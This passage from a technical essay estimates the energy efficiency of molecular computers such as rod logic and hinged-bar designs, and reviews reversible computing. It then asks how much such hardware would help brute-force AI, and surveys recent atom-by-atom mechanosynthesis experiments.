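Small size does help a single mind run faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across a human brain in about a thousandth of a second. An upload running ten thousand times faster would need the equivalent signal to cross it in a ten-millionth of a second, and a mechanical signal travels a millimetre in that time. A rod-logic upload at that speed would have to be about a millimetre wide or use electrical or optical links over longer distances.

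### A computer made of hinged bars

In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, Merkle, Moore and colleagues (2018) tried to remove the main source of friction in mechanical computers, which is parts sliding against each other. Their design uses only stiff bars, called links, and the pivots that join them, and two arrangements of these parts do all the logic.

One is the lock, which joins two hinged parallelograms with a connecting link. In each parallelogram, two side bars pivot on a fixed base and carry a third bar across their ends. The parallelogram stands upright for 0 and leans for 1. The connecting link is as long as the side bars. While both parallelograms stand upright, the link is parallel to all the side bars, so either parallelogram can lean. When one starts to lean, the link tilts with it and is no longer parallel to the side bars of the other. The other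 parallelogram then jams, because its bars would have to swing through different arcs. The lock can therefore hold 0 and 0, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, but not 1 and 1.

The other arrangement is the balance, a bar with a pivot in the middle and one at each end. The clock pushes the middle pivot. If a lock holds one end still, the other end has to move. The inputs determine which lock jams and therefore which end moves, and that movement is the output.

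Each bit uses two links, one that moves for 0 and one that moves for 1. Merkle and colleagues show how to build a NAND gate, an adder and a memory register this way. In the memory register, a four-phase clock drives a row of cells in turn, passing each bit along the row. The clock also keeps forces from building up along a chain, since a push travels at most two cells before it meets a lock. When the clock runs backwards, information moves from the outputs back to the inputs, so the design suits reversible computing.

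In a molecular version, the links would be rigid carbon structures and each joint would turn on single chemical bonds. Merkle and colleagues used an earlier simulation of such a joint to estimate its friction. At 100 million cycles per second, a joint would lose 2.4 × 10^-27 joules when turning about one radian (57 degrees). A whole lock contains several joints and would lose about ten times as much. A loss of 3.9 × 10^-26 joules per gate, equal to that of about sixteen joints, is less than 1/70,000 of the Landauer limit.

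To get from gates to FLOP, suppose that a multiplication takes 10,000 gate operations, in line with Cannell's count of switches, and that running it backwards to clear the scratch memory takes another 10,000. The result is

1 ÷ (20,000 × 3.9 × 10^-26 joules) = 1.28 × 10^21 FLOP per joule

The friction is so low partly because the machine is slow. Drag in a joint grows in proportion to its speed, so a gate that moves half as fast loses half as much energy in each operation. The energy lost multiplied by the time taken stays constant, at about 10^-34 joule-seconds for ten joints that each turn by a radian. For a machine with N gates that performs R gate operations per second in total, this implies

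power = c × R² ÷ N

where c is a constant that depends on the joints. Doubling the number of gates and running each at half speed does the same work on half the power. If gates were cheap, it would pay to build a great many and run them slowly.

Energy per operation can matter much more than gate size. The lock that Merkle and colleagues modelled contains 120,695 atoms and measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, which gives it nearly 400 times the volume of a rod-logic gate. A cubic centimetre packed with these locks could still perform about 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and friction would generate only about 0.65 watts of heat. Rod logic at the limit of Drexler's cooling would carry out 10^21 instructions per second in the same space, but would need 100 kilowatts.

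A cubic metre filled with locks would draw about 650 kilowatts, close to Yudkowsky's guess of a megawatt. It would perform around 8 × 10^26 FLOP/s, enough to match 800 billion human brains on Carlsmith's estimate. A real machine would do less, because the clock, memory and connections between gates would take up much of the space. Even at a hundredth of this density, a cubic metre would match the raw computing power of the whole human population.

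The machine would also have to avoid almost all erasure. On these figures, friction produces 7.8 × 10^-22 joules of heat per FLOP. Erasing one bit per FLOP would add nearly four times as much heat as friction does, and erasing ten would bring the computer down to roughly the Landauer figure in the table.

### Friction, momentum and random motion

Seet and colleagues pointed out that the friction figure doesn't include the energy needed to start and stop the parts of a mechanical gate in every cycle. Unless the machine recovers that energy each time, it loses far more this way than through friction in the joints.

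Merkle and colleagues suppose that half their lock's mass swings back and forth by 10 nanometres 100 million times per second, reaching a top speed of 6.3 metres per second. They found that the resulting forces are about a thousand times too weak to break a carbon bond. But the moving parts would carry about 1.8 × 10^-20 joules of energy, nearly half a million times the friction loss. To reach 1.28 × 10^21 FLOP per joule, the machine would have to recover all but about two parts in a million of this energy.

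Seet and colleagues compare this with the tiny vibrating arms in atomic force microscopes, which are among the best small springs available. In a very good vacuum, such an arm loses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its energy per radian of vibration. If the lock lost as small a fraction as the best of these arms, a full swing would lose about 10^-23 joules, almost 300 times the friction figure, and efficiency would fall to about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP per joule.

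That would still be about 300,000 times better than the Rubin. Seet and colleagues expect real logic gates to lose more energy than these arms do, because gates are neither perfectly stiff nor perfectly springy. If that made the design another ten times worse, it would still be about 30,000 times better than the Rubin and about a hundred times better than the silicon limit.

Seet and colleagues' own remedy is to make the gates so small and light that they have hardly more kinetic energy than heat gives them. Momentum then cannot carry a part into place, so the gate's shape has to hold it there at every step. The team simulated such gates as rigid clusters of beads, most about the size of a small cage-shaped hydrocarbon molecule, and included the random jostling from heat at room temperature.

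The simulation was first checked on a single bit. As the clock was slowed, the work needed to overwrite the bit fell towards kT ln 2, the minimum set by Landauer's rule. Running the process backwards recovered nearly the same amount of work.

Then they tested a NAND gate at 1.44 billion cycles per second. They saw no errors in 120,000 runs at room temperature, nor in the same number at two and four times that absolute temperature. The energy lost per cycle was proportional to the clock speed, as it should be in a reversible machine.

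Joining gates was much harder. When the team fed one gate's output directly into the next, the final answer was wrong in 4.6% of runs with two gates and 12.9% with three. Each added gate made the chain floppier, and the later gates sometimes acted before the signal had reached them.

The team solved the problem by making the gates act in turn and strengthening the signal at each one. A chain of four gates ran without errors even at three times room temperature. A half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits, also ran without errors at twice room temperature, in 4,800 runs of each possible change of inputs. This method makes the control system more complicated, since a chain of n gates needs n + 1 separately timed drives.

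These simulations are the most detailed tests of the idea described here, but the beads do not represent any particular molecule, the drag is approximate, and the team did not count the energy used by the external drives. The results make it credible that small circuits of this kind could work despite random motion, but they give little idea of how efficient a machine with a million gates would be.

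Drexler calculated how far heat would make the rods in rod logic vibrate, but one critic objected that he had left out the random movement of a whole rod along its channel. Whatever takes energy out of a moving part also shakes it at random, a rule called the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. Using Drexler's own friction figures, the critic estimated that the omitted movement could reach about 0.7 nanometres, roughly enough to cause a logic error.

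A defender of the design pointed out that knobs at the end of a rod's travel hold it in place, with a stiffness close to that of a chemical bond. The critic agreed that Drexler's figures would keep the rods in position, but thought the figures could not be right because they imply noise close to the lowest level quantum mechanics allows. Real assemblies of sliding parts should be far noisier, and the critic estimated that the true energy loss was two or three orders of magnitude higher than Drexler had calculated. Measurements lend this some support, because some of the best nanoscale bearings, made of nested carbon tubes, appear to have orders of magnitude more friction than Drexler assumed.

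If the critic is right, rod logic would perform only 10^13 to 10^14 instructions per joule, or perhaps 10^15 to 10^16 simple multiplications. That is about as efficient as the best possible silicon, so rod logic would no longer be a reason to expect a large jump in efficiency. Larger and slower rods would reduce the problem, but the critic doubted that they could then compete with transistors.

The hinged-bar computer avoids sliding, but similar doubts apply to it. Its constant of 10^-34 joule-seconds is about equal to the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, and the friction estimate comes from simulating a joint on its own. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that links would connect each joint more closely to its surroundings and might change the drag, and that joints placed too close together could disturb one another. A large advantage over silicon is still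 plausible for this design, but the last few orders of magnitude in the table deserve little confidence.

### Does a reversible computer have to erase its records?

Going beyond the Landauer figure requires computing without erasing information. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that this can save energy in a machine used more than once. He argues that a reversible computer has to store enough information to undo its work. Before its next task, it has to return to its starting state by erasing everything it stored as well as the old input. That erasure uses as much energy as the computer had saved. Wolpert added that physicists in his field regard the idea as a non-starter.

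Landauer himself at first believed something similar. As Frank recounts, he thought that setting unwanted information aside would only put off its erasure until the memory filled up. Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a way around this:

1. The computer works forwards and keeps a record of every step.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the whole calculation backwards, which turns the record back into blank memory.

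Only the input and the copy of the answer remain. The energy needed to erase them depends on their length, not on the number of steps in the calculation. A large language model may perform hundreds of billions of operations to produce one word, but recording its choice takes fewer than 20 bits. Wolpert is right about a machine that throws away its record, and right that a new input has to replace the old one. But for long calculations with short inputs and answers, Bennett's method avoids nearly all of the energy needed for erasure.

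This method roughly doubles the number of steps because it also runs the calculation backwards, and the record of a long calculation can take up an enormous amount of memory. Bennett and others later found methods that need less memory, but these take more steps because they repeat parts of the calculation. If a reversible machine needs ten times as many steps as a conventional one, it has to use less than a tenth of the energy per step to save energy overall.

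Wolpert also warns against confusing two meanings of "reversible". A calculation is logically reversible if its result determines its starting point. A physical process is thermodynamically reversible if it creates no entropy. A computer with wasteful hardware can lose as much energy running a logically reversible program as running an irreversible one. Bennett's method makes the logic reversible, but engineers still have to build parts that lose very little energy.

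Molecular Foundry's *Experiment shows magnetic chips could dramatically increase computing's energy efficiency* (2016) describes engineers who operated magnetic bits with the least energy loss that thermodynamics allows, known as the Landauer limit. They thought such chips might use as little as a millionth of the energy per operation that transistors used at the time. The result is good evidence that real devices can approach the limit, but operating one bit is much easier than running a processor, and the engineers did not try to go below the limit.

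### Reversible computing in silicon

Reversible computing does not require molecular parts. In an ordinary chip, a transistor suddenly connects a wire to the power supply, and half of the energy drawn turns into heat. For a wire with capacitance C and voltage V, the loss is ½CV². If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss is about

energy lost = (RC ÷ t) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the circuit. When t is a hundred times RC, the loss is a fiftieth of the usual amount. Engineers call such circuits adiabatic. They resemble the hinged-bar computer in one respect, since running them more slowly reduces the energy lost per operation. Real transistors also leak current all the time, so beyond some point a slower circuit wastes more through leakage than it saves.

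A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in the 1990s that adiabatic circuits could carry out any sequence of reversible logic, and its members designed complete reversible processors. According to Frank, who belonged to the group, many other circuits that engineers call adiabatic do not fully meet the requirements and lose more energy than necessary.

He blames the slow progress since then mainly on competition from ordinary chips, which improved so quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s that a new technology would have had to beat the chips of ten years later. This competition should weaken as conventional chips approach their limits. Funders of pure science also thought the work too practical, while industry thought it too radical.

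Vaire Computing, a start-up that Frank has joined, tested a silicon chip called Ice River in 2025. The chip uses a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as it does in a pendulum, to raise and lower the voltages gradually and recover part of the energy. The test showed a modest energy saving, far short of the many orders of magnitude calculated for molecular machines. Existing factories can make Vaire's chips, so reversible computing could start to improve AI hardware long before anyone builds a nanofactory.

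## What raw computing power buys without understanding

Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that someone would brute-force an AI on an extremely powerful nanocomputer, but he did not say how. He could have meant testing every possible program, simulating the evolution of brains, or training a general learning program on an enormous scale. Even molecular computers would be far too weak to test every program that might matter, and AI companies already train general learning programs on ordinary chips, so new hardware could make the most difference to simulated evolution.

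A gigawatt is a convenient power level for comparing the three because the largest data centres now draw about that much. Epoch AI estimates the power of the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle at 1.1 gigawatts.

### Testing every program

A computer program is a string of bits, so each added bit doubles the number of programs to test. Since a billion is about 2^30, a computer a billion times more powerful can search programs only 30 bits longer in the same time, which is less than four characters of ordinary text.

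Suppose testing one program takes 10^15 operations, about what a brain does in a second on Carlsmith's central estimate. In a year, rod logic running on a gigawatt would carry out about 3 × 10^32 instructions, enough to test every program of 58 bits, or seven characters. The hinged-bar computer is nearly 130,000 times as efficient, so on the same power it could test programs 17 bits longer.

Nobody knows how long the shortest program that learns as a person does would be, but it would almost certainly be more than nine characters. There are 10^301 possible programs that are 1,000 bits long, or about two lines of text, and no conceivable hardware could test them all.

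Some programs also run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin showed how to get around this by running all the programs in rotation and giving the shorter ones more time. Recognising success is harder. If a random 58-bit program had a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the test by luck, nearly 300 million useless programs would pass. Writing a test that only an intelligent program could pass takes some of the understanding that the search was supposed to replace.

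Natural selection cannot have worked by trying every possibility either. By one very rough estimate, between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. Even if all 10^40 had carried different DNA, they could have covered every possible sequence only up to a length of 66 letters, and the human genome has about three billion. Evolution succeeded because small changes to a working design often give another working design, so it could build on earlier designs.

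### Repeating evolution on a computer

Programmers can imitate natural selection. They create a population of programs that differ slightly, test each one, copy the best with further random changes, and repeat. They don't need a theory of intelligence to do this, and something like it has worked at least once, because natural selection produced human brains.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated the computation needed to simulate all the nervous systems that natural selection had to work with. They assumed that about 10^19 insects are alive at any time and that each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly. This is generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to cover birds, mammals, tiny crustaceans and other animals, which gave 10^25 neurons.

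The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on the detail of the model. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. One that reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million, and dividing the cell into many compartments multiplies that by a thousand to ten thousand. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units could take 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the very simple model.

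Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to fit a billion years of this into one year, or 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The low end looks like a mistake, because the inputs they list give at least 10^34 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total.

Ajeya Cotra reached a similar number in her 2020 draft report on biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes her method as treating computing power as the key bottleneck for AI that would transform the world. She estimated how much computing such an AI might need from several comparisons with biology, and evolution gave the highest figure. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that each computed about as much as a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP/s), and that the process took 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years:

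10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Both estimates count only the computation done by neurons and leave out what it would take to simulate the animals' environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum discussion, raises this problem. One participant thought the AI might play fairly simple games for an enormously long time, without a detailed physical world. Even simple games would have to use very little computation. Cotra's figures allow only 10,000 operations per second for each worm's brain, so an environment that needed more than this per worm would account for most of the total. Simulating every atom would be completely infeasible, though Shulman and Bostrom doubted that copying nature so closely would be the best way to evolve intelligence.

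The estimate also omits the possibility that evolution rarely produces intelligence, which could matter much more. Intelligent observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was, so human existence does not show that a second run would succeed. If only one Earth-like planet in a million produced intelligence, a project would need about a million runs on average, raising the compute required from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47. Shulman and Bostrom also considered odds of one in 10^1000.

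Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories that imply more observers, which favours theories that intelligence evolves easily. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, they should reason as if they had been randomly selected from the observers who actually exist, which does not provide this support for the view that intelligence evolves easily.

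Researchers can then look for evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Octopuses and crows, for instance, developed complex behaviour on branches of the family tree that do not lead to humans, and humans could have existed without them. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence rules out many, but not all, theories on which intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

### What a gigawatt could do

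The table compares Cotra's figure for evolution with a human lifetime of learning, which takes about 10^24 FLOP on Forethought's estimate.

| Hardware | Time to repeat evolution on one gigawatt | Energy for one human lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin site | 230 billion years | 20,000 kWh |
| Best possible conventional silicon | 700 million years | 60 kWh |
| Rod logic | 300 million years | 28 kWh |
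| Landauer-based ceiling | 100,000 years | 0.009 kWh |
| Links and rotary joints | 2,500 years | 0.0002 kWh |

The most important assumption is that one rod-logic instruction does the work of one FLOP. If a high-precision FLOP takes a hundred instructions, the time rises from 300 million years to 30 billion. If engineers built the same gates into small low-precision multipliers, which could be a hundred times more efficient, it would fall to 3 million years. The table also assumes that every machine runs at its rated efficiency and never waits for data, and that brains need as little computing as Carlsmith's central estimate implies.

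No project would start a run of 2,500 years. While hardware and algorithms keep improving, a developer who waits for better tools will finish sooner than one who starts a very long run now. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates the length beyond which waiting is faster. To repeat evolution in one year on one gigawatt, a project would have to cut the computation required about 2,500-fold with the hinged-bar design, or 300 million-fold with rod logic.

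Savings of that size are plausible, since natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Much of it acted on immune systems and other traits that a programmer doesn't need. It often worked against big brains, because they use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and it got stuck on designs that an engineer could have improved on. A programmer could select for reasoning ability alone, make the tests gradually harder, and judge each program without simulating its whole life.

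Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much this would save, but wrote that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". With a saving of five orders, the job would take nine days on the hinged-bar computer and about 3,000 years on rod logic. With ten, it would take 12 days on rod logic and 23 years on a gigawatt of Rubin chips. With 25, a single Rubin chip could do it in less than a second. A saving of 25 orders seems far too optimistic, given that researchers have run evolutionary programs on ordinary computers for decades.

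The uncertainty about the search method is therefore much larger than the roughly eight orders of magnitude between a Rubin and the best molecular design. Choosing better tests and starting points also takes knowledge of how intelligence works, so a version of simulated evolution that needs less compute is not entirely blind. Hardware and understanding can substitute for each other here, and a tenfold gain from either has the same effect.

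A lifetime of learning, by contrast, would take only about as much electricity at rod-logic efficiency as an American home uses in a day. Even a gigawatt of Rubins could in principle do the computing for 440,000 lifetimes a year, so the obstacle is the lack of a program that learns as efficiently as a person. Rod logic would let developers test 300 million different learning programs a year, each for a full lifetime. That is only enough to try every combination of 28 yes-or-no design choices, so researchers would need good guesses about which programs to try.

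### Is deep learning brute force?

AI companies do not start from random programs. In deep learning, the method behind all leading AI models, a developer chooses a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During the main stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. For a network that uses all its parameters on every token, the work is approximately

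training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Training a network with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably had the largest training run with a public estimate. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate of nearly 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times as many as GPT-1 took in 2018. The previous record in Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, was about half the GPT-6 Astra estimate. Forethought had projected 10^29 operations for GPT-6. Using Epoch AI's estimate instead shrinks the gap Forethought calculated between AI training and human learning from five orders of magnitude to three.

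Astra's training took about a thousand times as much computing as a human lifetime, but only a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. Much of the gap with evolution comes from backpropagation, the standard way to train a network. In evolution, the only feedback is whether a whole animal survived and reproduced. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, for all parameters at once. For a network with a trillion parameters, testing the changes one at a time would take a trillion predictions, while backpropagation takes about as much work as two.

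Deep learning is brute force in the sense relevant to Yudkowsky's forecast, because developers do not have to understand the abilities they produce. But it also depends on good algorithms and a vast amount of human writing, which already contains much of what people have worked out. Someone who lacked the algorithms or the writing would not get them from a nanocomputer.

Recent models show how much training methods matter. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers blamed weaker algorithms. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI had found better uses for computing power in post-training, the later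 stage when developers refine a model's behaviour.

With Astra, OpenAI returned to scaling up training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research as well as big investments in training, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Astra's gains on broader measures were smaller. It scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 162 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the two models the same overall score. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of computing power, because OpenAI changed its methods at the same time.

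A gigawatt of rod logic running for a year would perform 3 × 10^32 operations, about 300,000 times as many as Astra's training. At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, an increase that large would take eight or nine years. By Davidson and colleagues' rule of thumb, it would be worth nearly two steps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Getting it all at once could be very disruptive. But a gigawatt of Rubins running for a year would provide almost half of the increase, measured in orders of magnitude, without any molecular parts.

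### Thinking longer and trying again

Computing power can also help after training, when a model can reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a computer can recognise a correct answer, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of solving a problem in a thousand attempts, and a 99% chance in five thousand. Such brute force is powerful in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But if the model's chance per attempt is one in 10^30, a billion times more hardware makes almost no difference. Better training can raise the chance per attempt by many orders of magnitude, so it often achieves much more than extra attempts.

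In coding tests by Artificial Analysis, Astra scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol while using a third as many tokens. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Energy efficiency improved by only about 40% a year, so most of that saving must have come from elsewhere, including better models and software.

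Repeated attempts help less when it takes a lot of work to tell which result is best. Choosing the best of a thousand research reports could take longer than writing one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the organization's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its general index.

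### The objection from complexity theory

Some critics think that extra computing power will soon stop making AI more capable, whatever the hardware. They appeal to complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Ramez Naam argued that the work of designing a mind probably grows quickly with the mind's intelligence. If it grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI of intelligence 2 could design one of only √2, about 1.4, or 70% of its own level. Each generation would be less capable than the last, so there would be no runaway growth.

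The writer Gwern Branwen answers in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that design cannot work this way, because an AI could make another equally capable AI by copying itself. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but an AI can look for more hardware if each improvement takes more work than the last.

How much extra computing power helps depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, an AI with a million times the computing power could solve problems a thousand times larger. If the work doubles with every added element, it could handle only about 20 more elements. Molecular computers would therefore do little to help find exact solutions to the hardest problems.

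Branwen's stronger point is that people rarely need exact solutions to the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. There are 6 × 10^16 possible routes through just 20 cities, yet programmers have solved one problem with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the best possible length. Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that gets exponentially harder. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the structures of most proteins well by learning from known examples, without simulating the physics of folding.

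Small improvements can also have large consequences. By 2016 the best chess program had a rating that implied it would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the program would have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but humans have still changed the planet far more than cats have.

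Branwen has the stronger argument. Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve particular problems grows with their size, and it sets no useful upper limit on what an AI could achieve. But brute force still isn't enough, since programmers solved those enormous routing problems with clever algorithms, and AlphaFold 2 depended on a carefully designed network and decades of laboratory measurements.

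### Limits that denser hardware leaves in place

Training data would run short early. A common rule of thumb is to train on about twenty tokens for every parameter. By that rule, a gigawatt-year of rod logic could train a network with 1.6 × 10^15 parameters on about 3 × 10^16 tokens of text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public internet holds about 3 × 10^14 tokens of usable human writing, about a hundredth of that. An AI can generate its own data in games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can score the results, but elsewhere it may only repeat its own mistakes.

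Computers also have to move data to where they use it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the performance of chips running AI models can improve much more than their FLOP/s ratings suggest. Epoch AI reports that its new index of the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, while the world's raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Operations per joule, the measure used in most arguments about molecular computers, therefore leaves out much of what determines their usefulness.

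Packing parts closely shortens the distance signals must travel, but rod logic's mechanical signals are so slow that much of that advantage would be lost. With Drexler's cooling, a rod-logic computer drawing a gigawatt would fill a cube 22 centimetres wide, which a signal would take about 20 millionths of a second to cross. Light in a glass fibre travels four kilometres in that time, so without electrical or optical links, communication within a compact mechanical computer might be no faster than across a sprawling data centre.

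Some work also has to happen in order, such as training, where each step adjusts the network produced by the last. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the accumulated delays from these steps would limit training on modern GPU systems to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. Developers could go further with faster communication or by processing more data in each step. They are likely to run out of electrical power and chips first, so this limit matters little today, but it would matter to anyone who suddenly had a gigawatt of molecular computers.

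This problem would be worse for simulated evolution. Suppose each of Cotra's 10^16 seconds takes ten steps of a thousand clock cycles each. At 100 million cycles per second, the hinged-bar computer would need about 32,000 years to run them in order, however much power it had. Simulating shorter lives and fewer generations would reduce the time, but programmers would have to know which parts of evolution they could leave out. Even thirty years of one human's childhood and education would take 26 hours at ten thousand times human speed.

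Learning from the outside world is slower still. Every animal evolved under real physics, food and predators, while a simulation includes only what its makers know how to put in. Where scientists know the underlying laws, calculation can sometimes replace experiments. But no amount of computing can show how a new drug affects patients over five years if nobody understands the biology well enough to simulate it. An AI designing machines unlike any that exist would also have to find out which of its calculations were wrong.

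## Whether such hardware can be built, and how soon

Nobody has built any of the molecular computers described so far. To build one, engineers would have to put atoms in chosen places with very few mistakes, and repeat this often enough to make billions of parts. They would also have to join the parts into a working machine, find or tolerate the faulty ones, and supply power. Almost all experiments to date deal with placing atoms.

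*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists five milestones: forming bonds mechanically, making a three-dimensional structure that way, making a motor, making an assembler that can build other machines, and making an object large enough to see. Rintamaki thought researchers had clearly reached only the first. With results from 2025 and 2026, they have nearly reached the second.

### Making a bond by pushing

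In mechanosynthesis, a machine presses a reactive molecule, called the tool, against a chosen spot. In ordinary chemistry, molecules instead drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide hard enough.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, calculated that a hydrogen atom loses about 2 eV by moving from the silicon to the tool. While the tool and the silicon are well apart, a barrier of about 1.2 eV keeps the atom on the silicon. At 4 K, close to absolute zero, heat would almost never carry the atom across. As the machine brings the surfaces together, the barrier shrinks and then disappears, and the atom moves to the tool. The transfer worked in 27 of 28 trials.

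Releasing an atom is harder than grabbing one. The tool holds the atom by a chemical bond, so a bond somewhere between the tool and the surface has to break when the tool pulls back. If the wrong one breaks, the tool keeps the atom or pulls another atom out of the surface.

### Experiments with single atoms

Most of this work uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the small current that flows between them. In 1990, researchers at IBM used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms on nickel at 4 K to spell the company's name. Xenon hardly sticks to anything, so the researchers did not have to make or break strong bonds. Rintamaki gives more weight to a 2003 Japanese experiment, in which a related microscope removed single silicon atoms from a silicon surface at 78 K and put others back, using only mechanical force.

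Hydrogen lithography is closer to practical use. It starts with silicon covered by a single layer of hydrogen. Electrons from the microscope's tip knock off chosen hydrogen atoms, and a gas then reacts only with the exposed silicon. Researchers have used this to embed phosphorus atoms and make transistors that each depend on a single atom. But the gas molecules land in random orientations, and Barrera and colleagues note that the method has achieved true atomic precision with only a few elements.

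NIST's *Atom-by-atom fabrication* points out that the behavior of such devices depends strongly on the exact number and arrangement of their atoms, so a single misplaced atom can change it. The US Department of Energy's *Innovations in Scanning Tunneling Microscope Control Systems for High-throughput Atomically Precise Manufacturing* predicts that the first commercial products will serve expensive niches such as quantum computing.

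A microscope tip is a poor chemical tool because its atomic structure is usually unknown and can change during an experiment. CBN reversed the arrangement by making the moving part a flat silicon crystal and using tall molecules scattered on the opposite surface as the tips. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and a reactive pair of carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom. Because the chemists designed the molecules, they know what each tool is made of. They can also move to a fresh one after every reaction.

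With this apparatus, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon on silicon at 4 K. For each pair of carbon atoms, the team went through five steps:

1. It knocked two neighbouring hydrogen atoms off the silicon crystal with a voltage pulse, leaving two reactive spots.
2. It removed the iodine cap from a tool molecule.
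3. It lined the tool up with the two spots, turned the voltage off and pressed the surfaces together.
4. It pulled them apart and took an image. If nothing had changed, it tried again 50 picometres deeper, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair.
5. Once the pair had left the tool and settled across the two spots, the team checked the result with a fresh molecule.

This succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team drew an X from nine pairs (18 carbon atoms). Such pairs stayed in place for days to weeks. The team also added a second pair to one already on the surface, forming a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. A pattern of two such chains side by side took four placements, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. If the failures are independent, the whole pattern would succeed about 70% of the time.

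The same kind of tool was much less predictable on bare silicon, where it deposited its carbon in only 54% of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) modified the tool to remove silicon atoms deliberately. They replaced the one germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size. One operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, which the team found and removed.

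These are excellent results for chemistry, but building a computer would require far better ones. A rod-logic gate contains about 2,800 atoms. If a machine placed them in pairs with a success rate of 93%, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be less than one in 10^40. To have a 50% chance of building one lock for the hinged-bar computer without a mistake, the machine would need an error rate of about one in 90,000 placements or lower. A run of 100 successes cannot show that a tool is this reliable, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

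### How many atoms an hour

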